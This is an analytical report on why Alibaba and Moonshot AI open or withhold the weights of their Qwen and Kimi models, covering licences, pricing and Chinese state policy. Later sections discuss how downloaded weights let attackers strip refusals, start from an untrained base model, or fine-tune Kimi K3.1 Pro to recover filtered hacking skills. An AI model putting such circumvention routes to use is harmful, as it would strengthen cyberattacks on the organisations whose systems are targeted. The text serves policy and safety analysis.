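A better test would compare Alibaba with a cloud company that kept its models closed, or count the new cloud customers who had first used a downloaded Qwen model. Alibaba has published no such count. Its reported growth was faster in late 2026, after a year of keeping most of its strongest models closed, than in 2025. This makes it harder to credit the growth to openness, though it doesn't show that closing models helped, because demand for AI was rising everywhere in that period.

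Revenue growth doesn't guarantee profit. In the September 2026 quarter, Alibaba's capital spending rose 60% to 50.48 billion yuan, and its free cash flow, the cash left after that spending, was minus 34.47 billion yuan. That pressure gives Alibaba reason to examine what each part of its AI budget earns.

### The dispute over Qwen in 2026

That question divided Alibaba early in 2026. Lin Junyang and Hui Binyuan, a Qwen researcher who worked on coding, left the company. Zhou Jingren, formerly chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, took charge of the AI division. The Financial Times attributed the departures to internal disagreements over strategy, citing a staff memo and two people familiar with the matter. Managers had pressed Lin about the cost of training open models, especially after MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot released models around the lunar new year that were better than Qwen at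 coding.

One person familiar with Alibaba's strategy told the newspaper that Lin's team was "too focused on benchmark rankings and open source" and that this brought no value to the cloud business. Tsai had said nearly the opposite in Dubai about two months earlier. The same person praised Zhou as capable and in control, so this account probably favours the side that won. Alibaba declined to comment. The departures and the new management are well supported, but claims about what each side wanted come mostly from unnamed insiders.

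The two positions are easier to reconcile if they refer to different ways of selling AI. Tsai's argument works well for a company that rents out chips, because more applications of any kind increase demand for them. In March 2026 Eddie Wu told investors that selling the use of models, which Alibaba calls model-as-a-service, would become a main source of cloud growth. It was then a small, low-margin part of the business. He also put model training and applications into one new unit, Alibaba Token Hub, to make money from them faster. ByteDance, a growing competitor, already organised its cloud sales around the tokens its customers use. A company that charges by the token needs a model that customers can't get for less from another host, and publishing the weights lets other hosts undercut its price.

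Alibaba had begun to hold back its best models before the dispute. It had sold the Max models, its largest, only as a hosted service since the line began in January 2025. In spring 2026, it kept more of its range closed. Jordamøn (2026) counted three closed Alibaba models in three days: an image generator, Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus. He also noticed newer versions of Alibaba's image and video models appearing on a commercial site but not on Hugging Face. A source told the Financial Times that Alibaba still planned to release advanced open models in some areas.

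### A flagship opened in August and another closed in November

Alibaba reversed this policy within months. On 19 July 2026 it previewed Qwen3.8-Max, called it second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and promised to publish its weights. The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026) noted that Moonshot had announced Kimi K3, a slightly larger model, days earlier. Alibaba released the weights in August, the first time it had done so for a Max model.

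The downloadable version differed slightly from the hosted one Alibaba sold. It handled only text, and users could not turn off the step-by-step reasoning it writes before each answer. The hosted version also accepted images, came with built-in tools and could read a million tokens by default. Alibaba thus gave away the central part of its flagship model but kept some features for paying customers.

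Qwen4-Max followed on 16 November without open weights. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) quotes a press release in which Alibaba promised "smaller-scale models from the Qwen4 series" with open weights, without giving sizes or a date. The first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came on 4 December. It has 35 billion parameters but uses 3 billion for each token, and a compressed version runs on a single graphics card. Alibaba released it under Apache 2.0, according to ITHome's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型*. Alibaba also offered it on its paid platform that day, according to Eastmoney's *阿里开源Qwen4中等尺寸模型* (2026), and could run it there on chips from its own design unit, T-Head.

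| Generation | Larger model | Its weights | Smaller open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 (spring 2026) | Qwen3.6-Plus | closed | Qwen3.6-27B |
| Qwen3.8 (August 2026) | Qwen3.8-Max | open, text only, custom licence | Qwen3.8-27B |
| Qwen4 (November and December 2026) | Qwen4-Max | closed | Qwen4-35B-A3B |

Most of the public benefits that Alibaba advertises come from its smaller models, which remain open, because start-ups and university laboratories can afford to adapt them. The largest model, Qwen4-Max, is closed, so customers cannot choose who hosts it and have to accept Alibaba's price and data policy or use a different model.

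### Commercial and cyber-safety explanations

Alibaba said its safety measures for Qwen4-Max included keeping training data about finding and fixing software flaws, removing data meant to improve attacks, and adding training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). It also said its internal tests had found no evidence that the model would significantly help users carry out dangerous tasks, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*, a Vietnamese news report. Alibaba did not explain in these statements why it withheld the weights.

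The explanations for the missing weights came from reporters. Ding and Anderson, writing for Bloomberg on 17 November, mentioned them in an article about Chinese developers reducing their models' attack skills after the government proposed export limits on such technology. They noted that open weights attract hackers, who can run the models on their own machines. An earlier Bloomberg report, published in The Straits Times as *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, connected Alibaba's new security measures with worries about open-weight models, but did not say that those worries were why the weights stayed closed. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* took the commercial view that Alibaba could keep its flagship closed and still maintain an open platform with the smaller models.

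The cyber-safety explanation is technically plausible. By keeping the weights private, Alibaba keeps its filters in place and stops users from training away the model's refusals. Removing attack material from the training data would be harder for outsiders to reverse, but a model that is good at finding flaws to fix is also useful for exploiting them. The draft export limits add a legal reason for caution. They could restrict overseas use of models that officials consider world-leading, and Alibaba could withdraw a hosted model from foreign users but could not recall released weights.

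Alibaba's own test results fit poorly with this explanation. If the model gives no significant help with dangerous tasks, safety is a weak reason to withhold it, unless Alibaba doubts its tests or expects people to retrain the model. Other developers have also reduced the danger without closing their models. Ding and Anderson report that Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

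The commercial explanation fits more of the record. Alibaba kept its Max models closed from January 2025, long before the incidents of summer 2026. It opened Qwen3.8-Max after American developers had reported that their models had attacked other companies' systems. Moonshot had just published a stronger open model, Kimi K3, and Alibaba added a licence that restricts large competing hosts. Alibaba could fairly have argued that its release added little risk, because Kimi K3 was already available and scored 60 to Qwen3.8-Max's 58 on a general index of model ability. It does not seem to have made that argument in public.

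Alibaba charges a quarter less for the closed Qwen4-Max than it did for Qwen3.8-Max, although a company that closes a model to escape competition from other hosts might be expected to charge more. The price fell from $2 to $1.50 per million input tokens and from $6 to $4.50 per million output tokens. Qwen4-Max also uses about a quarter fewer parameters for each token, 71 billion instead of 95 billion, so Alibaba may have passed on the saving. Closed weights protect Alibaba from other companies selling Qwen4-Max, but it still competes with companies selling Kimi or DeepSeek.

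Between the August and November releases, Beijing proposed the export limits, and researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Either event could have influenced Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed, though the company already had commercial reasons to do so. The commercial explanation will be much more plausible if a competitor publishes a stronger open model and Alibaba responds by opening Qwen4-Max, as it did with Qwen3.8-Max. If Alibaba keeps the model closed even after such a release, the safety and legal explanations will deserve more weight.

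## Moonshot AI: why Kimi K2's weights were released

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2, the first large model it had opened, on 11 July 2025. It was a start-up that depended on outside investors, without a cloud business like Alibaba's or a hedge fund like DeepSeek's behind it. The company gave only a short explanation for the release, but Justin Wong, a Moonshot engineer, gave a fuller one in a personal essay that month. He wrote that open release would win Moonshot attention, bring it help from outside developers and push it to build better models.

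### The release and its licence

According to Moonshot AI's release post, *Kimi K2*, the model has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot published two versions. Kimi-K2-Base has had only its initial training on text and is meant for people who want to train it further. Kimi-K2-Instruct has had more training so that it can hold conversations and use tools. Its files take up 958.52 gigabytes, and Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, thought it might be the largest open-weight model yet.

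Moonshot designed K2 to work as an agent, a program that carries out a task by running commands, editing files or searching the web. According to ChinaTalk's *Kimi*, an article on the release, the engineers first had a model generate hundreds of everyday settings, such as food delivery, and thousands of tools for them. They then had simulated users set tasks for simulated agents, scored the results and kept the good attempts as training data. They wanted K2 to be able to use any set of tools, including ones it had never seen.

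Moonshot added a clause to K2's MIT licence asking the makers of very large commercial products to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently in them, but it charges them no fee. Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal* called the licence "somewhat annoying, but technically easy to comply with". Moonshot used the same modified licence for K2 Thinking in November 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*) and kept the display clause for K2.5 in January 2026.

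### A closed chatbot losing ground

Kimi began as a closed chatbot known for handling very long documents. In June 2024 it was the most-used AI app in China, with about 22.8 million visits a month, according to *fast-following the Moonshot* (2025), an essay on the discussion site The Motte. ChinaTalk reports that Moonshot spent more on advertisements that year than any other Chinese AI company. The Motte essay puts this spending at about 200 million yuan a month by autumn 2024, but Liu (2026), who spent 100 hours inside the company for the Chinese magazine Renwu, mentions a monthly budget in the tens of millions.

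Even so, Moonshot could not keep up with ByteDance, whose Doubao chatbot had more than 100 million monthly users by late 2024, according to KrASIA's *Is Kimi K2 strong enough to spark China’s next “DeepSeek moment?”*. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and its app overtook Kimi within weeks. At Moonshot's annual meeting in March, the human resources team asked how to answer candidates who also had an offer from DeepSeek.

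Some of the technical staff were pleased. One of them told Liu that "in a way, DeepSeek saved us", because it had shown that a little-known Chinese start-up could earn worldwide respect with a good enough model. He was speaking in early 2026, when Moonshot was thriving, so he may have remembered the mood as better than it was. But the company did act quickly, cutting most of its outside advertising in February 2025. According to Wong, chief executive Yang Zhilin also stopped work on the K1 series and put all the company's resources into K2 and its successors. Wong added that after the cuts, the app appeared on the second page of results for "kimi" in half of China's app stores.

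Yang had earlier argued against opening strong models. In February 2024 he told Tencent News that open models would not catch up with closed ones any time soon, and that if he had a leading model, opening it "would most likely be unreasonable", because it was usually laggards who did that. ChinaTalk found no statement from the time of K2 explaining the change, but suggested that DeepSeek's success had shown Chinese founders that openness could work.

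Yang may have released K2's weights without changing his mind. By mid-2025 Moonshot was behind DeepSeek in reputation and ByteDance in users, so by his 2024 reasoning it had become the kind of company that opens a model. If that was his thinking, taking the lead would give Moonshot less reason to publish its weights.

### What the company said and what Wong said

In the release post, Moonshot wrote that K2 made advanced agentic intelligence "more open and accessible than ever". It offered the base version to researchers and builders who wanted full control over adapting it. In the technical report, Moonshot said it wanted to speed up progress on agents by letting others study, improve and use the model. Neither document mentions the company's commercial position.

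Wong was more candid, but he was writing as an employee. He published his essay on his own site and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. When discussing the end of the advertising campaign, he said that management's intentions were above his level. The essay is therefore good evidence of what people on the K2 team believed, but weaker evidence of why Yang approved the release.

In ChinaTalk's translation, his first reason was that "we obviously wanted to gain some recognition", and a closed K2 would have received much less of it. The second was that outside developers could do work Moonshot had no staff for. The third, which he thought mattered most, was that publishing the weights meant holding the company to a higher technical standard, because anyone with the same files should be able to reproduce its results.

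Wong's third reason was that if outsiders can download a model, the model itself has to be good. A company running a closed chatbot can hide its weaknesses by sorting users' requests into hundreds of types and sending each to a different model or a hand-written procedure. Wong had heard rumours that some large companies did this, according to the machine translation that Kellogg (2025) discussed in *Bluesky Thread*. He thought it might be the cheapest way to make a pleasant product, but that it does not lead to AGI and that a start-up trying it would lose to larger companies with more people to polish the product.

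### Attention

K2 did attract attention. It had more than 100,000 downloads on Hugging Face within 48 hours, according to the AI Proem newsletter article *Moonshot AI's Founder*. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, it soon processed more tokens than Grok 4, the closed model from Elon Musk's xAI. Perplexity, an American AI search company, announced that it would train K2 further and offer it to its own users, which it could not have done without the weights.

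K2 was attractive for its low price as well as its openness. At the prices KrASIA reported, a programmer whose coding agent read 5 million tokens and wrote 200,000 in a day would pay about $3.25 with K2 and $18 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Traffic to Kimi's website had already risen 30% in June, the month before the release, so the company's recovery had begun while its chatbot was still closed.

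The most prominent user came later, in March 2026, when the American company Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, launched its Composer 2 model, built on Kimi K2.5. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported this and added that the American laboratory Thinking Machines had used K2.5's outputs to train its Inkling model. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Cursor, Kimi & the Open Source Imperative*, took Cursor's choice as a sign of how much innovation depends on open models. Building on K2.5 is a much stronger endorsement than downloading it, since Cursor's own product depended on the model.

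The Cursor case also shows a limit of the licence, since Moonshot apparently got its recognition from Chinese observers rather than from the display clause. Cursor's revenue had already passed $500 million a year in June 2025, or about $42 million a month, twice the $20 million a month at which the clause applies. Unless Cursor had agreed other terms with Moonshot, it had to show its users the Kimi name. Yet Liu writes that Chinese observers accused Cursor of relying heavily on Kimi's model, which they would hardly have needed to do if Cursor had displayed the name.

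### Help from outside developers

Wong cited an example of outside help: within 24 hours, developers had adapted K2 to MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own computers, and had made a 4-bit version. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the terabyte or so of memory that K2 needs, usually with some loss of accuracy. Willison noted on the day of the release that a 4-bit K2 was already running on two Macs. The American start-up Unsloth also published compressed files, *Kimi K2 Instruct GGUF*, for programs that run models on ordinary hardware.

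These versions made K2 easier to run but no more capable, and most people still could not use it at home. Two days after releasing K2.5 in January 2026, Moonshot's researchers answered questions for three hours on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. According to *Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 is 'open,' 595GB, and built for agent swarms*, a reposted press article, the forum's users mainly wanted a version small enough to run. By then Moonshot was doing part of the compression itself and had released K2 Thinking in 4-bit form.

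Moonshot's use of DeepSeek's work is the clearest case of a company gaining from open research. K2 closely follows the mixture-of-experts design of DeepSeek-V3, but uses 8 of 384 experts for each token where V3 uses 8 of 256. A Moonshot engineer wrote, in a post translated by ChinaTalk, that the team had tested many other designs and none had clearly beaten V3. Because DeepSeek had published its design in a technical report, Moonshot could avoid a risky experiment on a model that was expensive to train.

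Moonshot has in turn published its own training methods, including a way to keep training stable at a trillion parameters. It is harder to show that Moonshot has used improvements other companies made to its work. In March 2026, Yang told the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing that open models such as K2.5 were becoming a new standard. He said hardware makers often have to run open models to prove the performance of their products, as GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026) reported. If chip companies tune their products for K2.5, Moonshot's own running costs should fall. Yang has an interest in making this argument, but it is sound, because a chip maker cannot run a model without its weights.

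### A model that strangers can test

Wong's argument about standards is plausible but limited. Outsiders who have the weights can run a model without Moonshot's filters or hidden procedures, and they soon found faults in K2. KrASIA's article mentioned wordy answers and code worse than Claude's, and the Motte essay described frequent made-up facts. In September 2025 Moonshot published updated weights that were better at coding and could read longer documents. But closed developers also update their models in response to complaints, so the update does not show that openness made the difference.

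Publishing weights also doesn't prevent a developer from training for well-known public tests. A company rewarded mainly with attention has a strong reason to seek high scores on them, which may help explain the weaker results on private tests that Epoch AI noted. People who download the model can verify its published score, but they need new tests to learn whether the model is as good as that score suggests.

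A model's performance depends on the software around it as well as its weights. Moonshot AI acknowledged in its release post that K2 did worse at building complete software projects from a single prompt than when it worked inside an agentic framework, software that lets it act, check the result and try again. An outsider with the same weights but different software may get different results. Wong accepted that other people might build better software around the model. If someone made a cooler product with K2's weights, he wrote, he would complain to Moonshot's own product team.

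### Money after K2.5

Moonshot did well after it released K2.5. Liu wrote in March 2026 that its revenue, fundraising and valuation had all been breaking records. The valuation had passed 120 billion yuan (about $16 billion), up from about $4 billion in December 2025. She gives no revenue figure, and a valuation mostly measures what investors expect a company to earn later. K2.5 was also a better model than K2, so customers might have paid for it even if it had been closed.

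Cursor's choice does little to settle this, because a company that runs the weights itself only has to display Moonshot's name. To earn money from such a user, Moonshot has to sell it something else, such as API access or help with training. AI Proem argued in 2025 that companies like Moonshot would struggle to earn high margins because they supply models for products they do not control. That describes Moonshot's relationship with Cursor quite well.

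Open weights may also help Moonshot commercially by letting other companies host Kimi for customers it lacks the computing power to serve. Neither Moonshot nor Wong mentioned this use in 2025. Moonshot is short of computing power, and users complained that its API was slow and unstable after K2 came out. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* made this argument about Kimi K3, for which Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after the launch. However, the other hosts keep the income, so K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to reach an agreement with Moonshot first.

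### Misuse in the reasoning

Neither Moonshot nor Wong mentioned misuse in their reasons for releasing K2. Wong's three reasons concern what Moonshot and other developers gain. The release post has a section on limitations, but it covers only performance, such as overlong answers and incomplete tool calls. The technical report does include safety tests.

Yang came closer to discussing risk in an old podcast interview. As AI Proem paraphrased it, he said that if AI development went wrong, only a few people would control the technology, and that open, personalised models could help prevent this. He may well have believed it, although Liu says Moonshot insisted on closed models early on. Concentrated control is a danger that open release might reduce, but Yang's argument, like Liang Wenfeng's, leaves out the harm that users of an open model might do.

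Moonshot could have argued that the marginal risk was small. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were already available for download, so anyone who wanted an open model to write scam messages had one. This argument is weaker for K2's skill at carrying out long tasks with tools, the ability Moonshot advertised most. An attacker could use the same skill to break into computer systems, and K2 was better at such work than earlier open models.

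Kimi-K2-Base raises a separate problem because it had not gone through the later stage of training in which developers usually teach models to refuse some requests. Someone who wanted a model without refusals could start from the base model, with no refusal training to remove.

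## Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro: open weights with a stricter licence and less cyber skill

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026, a year after K2, and published its weights on 27 July. Until then, customers could use it only through Moonshot's own apps and API. Moonshot AI wrote in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that it was settling technical details with hosting companies and open-source maintainers. The delay also made Moonshot the only seller of a model in heavy demand.

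K3 was much more expensive than K2. A programmer whose coding agent reads 5 million tokens and writes 200,000 in a day would pay $18 at K3's full prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. That is more than five times K2's price, and the same as Claude Sonnet 4 cost for this work when K2 came out. But Moonshot charges only $0.30 per million for input its servers have recently processed, which it says is more than 90% of the input in coding work. At 90%, the programmer would pay about $6.

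### A smaller gap to the closed models

Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but few other models were ahead of it. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reported that it ranked second on an index from the testing company Vals AI and third on one from Artificial Analysis, a similar firm, and called it clearly the strongest open model yet. K3 did less well on some other tests. When Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents working at a command line, K3 solved 13% of the tasks. The British and American government testing institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found K3 far behind the best American models at attacking software.

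K2's release had been easier to defend because DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were already available. K3 had no open equal, so its defenders could not argue that releasing it added little risk because a similar model could already be downloaded. Interconnects estimated that K3 had cut the lag behind closed models from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. Its author regards that lag as a natural buffer against misuse. He thought that even releasing the weights of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model for cyberattack and defence, would have done relatively little harm in July 2026, but he did not expect the same of much stronger models.

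K3's size limits who can misuse a private copy. Its files total 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. K3's weights already come in the 4-bit format that halved K2's memory needs, so outside developers cannot repeat that saving. A state or a well-funded gang could run its own copy, but a lone criminal is more likely to rent access from a hosting company.

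A private copy of K3 also differed less from Moonshot's own service than one might expect. When the two institutes tested K3 before Moonshot released the weights, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attacks. Because the hosted K3 refused little, publishing the weights mainly gave attackers privacy, the freedom to retrain the model and a copy that Moonshot could not switch off.

### What the K3 licence allows

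K2's licence required very large products to display the model's name. K3's licence keeps that condition and adds a stricter one for companies that sell access to models ("Model as a Service" businesses). If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose.

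Moonshot AI defines the restricted business as giving others access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, in a way that lets them meaningfully control the inputs, parameters or training data. This covers an ordinary API, but not a product that uses the model only inside particular features or a service that only passes requests to someone else's host. Internal use is exempt from both conditions, as is use through Moonshot's own products or its certified hosting partners.

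The companies in this table are invented.

| Company | Use of K3 | What Moonshot requires |
|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | Fine-tunes it on medical papers and publishes the result | Keep the copyright and licence notice |
| Bank with revenue of $9 billion a year | Runs it on its own machines for staff only | Keep the notice |
| Hosting start-up with revenue of $8 million a year | Sells API access | Keep the notice, until revenue passes $20 million |
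| Cloud company with revenue of $700 million a year | Sells API access | A separate agreement |
| Maker of a code editor that earns $40 million a month | Builds it into the editor | Display "Kimi K3" prominently |

The start-up might not stay exempt for long. If it earned $1 million in its first month and its monthly income then rose by $250,000 every month, it would have earned a total of $18 million after nine months and $21.25 million after ten. Income from other products also counts, so a company that earns very little from hosting K3 can still need an agreement.

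If the editor maker began selling API access to another model, it would become a "Model as a Service" business and would need Moonshot's agreement to keep using K3 in its editor. The clause would also cover a company such as Alibaba, which sells access to Qwen, if it put K3 into a shopping app on its own servers. A large cloud company could not avoid the clause by hosting the university's fine-tuned version instead, because that version is a derivative work.

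The newsletter Interconnected (not Interconnects) called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot's clause therefore leaves only small hosts free to compete with it on price. Alibaba set its threshold for Qwen3.8-Max at $50 million a year. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most of them at exactly Moonshot's price. Their agreements with Moonshot may have set that price, or the companies may have seen no reason to charge less for a model in short supply.

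Willison gave Moonshot credit for calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source" in its own materials. "Open weight" is the accurate term for a model whose licence has a hosting clause like this one, but a Moonshot press release quoted by Fortune (2026) called K3 the company's "most powerful open-source coding model to date".

### Which reasons for openness survive

Justin Wong, the Moonshot engineer, gave three reasons for releasing K2, and two of them still apply fairly well to K3. K3 attracted at least as much attention as K2, and anyone with enough hardware can still check whether the model performs as Moonshot claims. His other reason, help from outside developers, applies more to hosting companies and chip makers than to hobbyists, few of whom can run a model this large. Moonshot has contributed code that lets vLLM, a widely used program for running models, handle K3's design. It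 also published some of the software it uses to train and run large models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

The arguments about cheap access and independence from a single supplier are weaker for K3. A bank with its own data centre can run the model for its staff without involving Moonshot. A smaller company has to rent it, usually from a host that needs Moonshot's consent, so Moonshot can influence who sells K3 and on what terms. A host may also add its own restrictions. Databricks, an American data company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers to use them to build competing AI systems, although K3's public licence contains no such ban. Yang Zhilin's hope that open models would keep a few people from controlling AI is also in tension with a licence that gives his company this much influence over the market.

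Yang argued in 2024 that a leading company had little reason to open its models. K3 was ahead of every other open model but still behind the best closed ones, and Moonshot released its weights while keeping most of the hosting business. This roughly fits Yang's earlier view, since the company was only partway to the lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Scientific American that Moonshot could keep selling API access and subscriptions after the release. The licence protects the API income from the largest competitors.

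None of this directly reduces misuse. The licence requires users to obey the law, but criminals will ignore that requirement. The public licence does not require hosts to monitor use, though Moonshot could add that duty to its agreements with large hosts. This would give Moonshot some of the oversight that developers normally give up when they release a model's weights.

### Filtering the training data of K3.1 Pro

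Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. It is the same size as K3, and Moonshot made it by training K3 much more on practical tasks. The full price fell by a third, to $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. In tests by Artificial Analysis, the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 13% to 67%, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) in VentureBeat.

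Its ability to attack software also grew. Moonshot noticed during development that the model was getting better at finding flaws as the training expanded, and traced this to security material in the data, according to KV.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a Belarusian news report. Some of the material was in the text used for mid-training, a stage in which a developer continues training a model on selected documents. The rest was in the reinforcement-learning environments, simulated workplaces where the model attempts tasks, some of which involved finding vulnerabilities, and a program rewards success. Moonshot removed the cyber material from both stages and kept the general programming work, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

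Refusal training leaves the dangerous skill in the weights, where further training can uncover it. If the developer never teaches the model the skill, an attacker has to do so. In a September report, Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI had identified data filtering as a possible safeguard for open models, according to Colville, an analyst who writes the newsletter *AI Under Heaven*.

Moonshot measured the filter's effect by training a second version without it. In its internal test, xdev-bench-hard, models have to exploit recently discovered flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered one 81.0%. K3 had solved 33.3%.

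The filter can look weak or fairly effective, depending on the comparison. The unfiltered model scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and the filter removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. But the filtered model failed 19% of the tasks, twice as many as the unfiltered one. For an attacker who can try many targets, or the same target repeatedly, the 81% of tasks the filtered model still completed matter more than the extra failures.

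The filter probably did so little partly because Moonshot applied it late. K3.1 Pro started from K3, so leaving material out of the new training could slow further gains but not remove the skill K3 already had. Another reason is that exploiting a flaw draws on general programming ability. According to Colville, Moonshot's team concluded that better coding data had improved the model's cyber skills in general. Colville infers that filtering slows such gains without stopping them.

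### Scores after the filtering

Moonshot tested only its own filter, and nobody outside the company has checked the comparison. But Artificial Analysis independently tested the finished model. The table combines its results, as Franzen reported them, with Moonshot's published scores, which ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reprinted.

| Test | Source of scores | K3 | K3.1 Pro | Other open model | Closed model |
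|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xdev-bench-hard | Moonshot | 33.3 | 81.0 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 85.7 | not given |
| ExploitBench | Moonshot | not given | 74.7 | GLM-5.3: 54.4 | GPT-6 Astra: 100 |
| ExploitGym | Moonshot | not given | 20.7 | GLM-5.3: 15.0 | GPT-6 Astra: 42.4 |
| Cyber Index | Artificial Analysis | 41 | 64 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 57 | not given |

Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro the highest cyber scores of any open-weight model. Colville reports that Artificial Analysis also found that the model refused none of the questions on safety grounds, whereas Alibaba's Qwen refused some. People who download K3.1 Pro therefore don't need to remove refusals before using its remaining cyber skill.

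Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. K3.1 Pro meets that standard on the published scores, because GPT-6 Astra did much better on both exploit tests. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, described the aim more strictly, as not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. The evidence on that is mixed, because DeepSeek's model scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test but lower on Artificial Analysis's.

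The stricter standard is closer to marginal risk, because attackers cannot freely use every closed model. Ding and Anderson report, for example, that Anthropic has given its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations for defensive work. Moonshot's own standard also loosens whenever a closed developer makes a stronger model, since the frontier then moves up. KV.by reports that Moonshot intends to gradually expand what its open models can do.

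Moonshot also argued that a capable open model lets more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old, neglected systems. It had not offered this net-benefit justification for K2. The benefit is plausible, but patching a neglected system usually takes staff as well as a model, and the organisations least able to fix their software may also be the least able to run K3.1 Pro. Removing security material from the training probably also made the model somewhat worse at defence.

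### The weights and the risk of retraining

Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face on time, on 4 November (5 November in Beijing). Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported that the licence kept the $20 million hosting clause and the display condition. The release went ahead about three weeks after China proposed export limits on some AI hacking tools.

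Anyone who downloads the model can try to teach it the cyber skills Moonshot left out, and the licence expressly permits fine-tuning. Training material is not hard to find, because researchers publish detailed accounts of software flaws after vendors have fixed them. Reinforcement learning is also suited to these skills, since a program can check automatically whether an attack worked. The model already solves 81% of Moonshot's tasks, so an attacker would need to do much less training than Moonshot did. That would still take a large cluster of chips and people who know how to train a model of this size, which most criminals don't have but a government could get.

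Some attackers may not need to retrain the model. K3.1 Pro can read up to a million tokens at once, enough for several technical manuals, so they could put the missing information into the prompt. This works better for facts about a particular program than for skills that take practice.

How much protection the filtering gives therefore depends on how much effort it takes to regain the lost 9.5 points. Someone could measure this by fine-tuning the released weights on public security material and recording how much training they need to match the unfiltered version. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that stripping out such material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but that no existing method could remove the risk completely.

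## State support for open models, and the export limits proposed in October 2026

When Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November 2026, Chinese leaders were promoting open models at home and abroad, while two ministries were consulting on export limits for the most capable ones. Liang Wenfeng had argued in 2024 that China should contribute inventions. The government now makes a similar case for openness, but it can also forbid companies from releasing their models.

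### Chip controls and national standing

In October 2022 the United States began blocking sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it has tightened the rules several times since. The resulting chip shortage gives Chinese developers a practical reason to publish weights, because other companies can then serve some of the users and leave the developer more chips for training.

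*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) gives several reasons why Chinese officials might welcome open-weight releases. DeepSeek's R1 showed that China was less far behind than the world, and probably many Chinese officials, had believed. Qwen put Chinese technology into software around the world, and people who build on it may think better of China or buy Chinese cloud services. Cheap open models also put pressure on American AI companies' prices while the US government uses chip controls to hold China back. China gains these benefits even when the developers earn little, so officials may value a release more than the company's own investors do.

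The newest American control is a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It covers some data centres outside China that rent out large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on such data centres more than other Chinese developers do. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations estimated that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Moonshot may not lose all of it, because the department will consider each operator's request to continue.

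Chip controls don't fully explain open release, though. ByteDance works under the same controls and keeps its main models closed.

### What China's leaders have endorsed

The State Council, China's cabinet, used the slogan "open source and openness" (开源开放) in its 2017 plan for AI. According to Colville, the drafters wanted technology to pass both ways between civilians and the military, and they argued that engineers who shared their code, tools and products would quickly build up a Chinese AI industry. The drafters can't have had the weights of large language models in mind, because, as Webster points out, the Google paper that led to those models had come out only days before the plan.

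President Xi Jinping used the slogan on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. In the first of four views on the international development of AI, he said countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". In the second, he called for more awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable. He closed by asking for better safeguards against loss of control.

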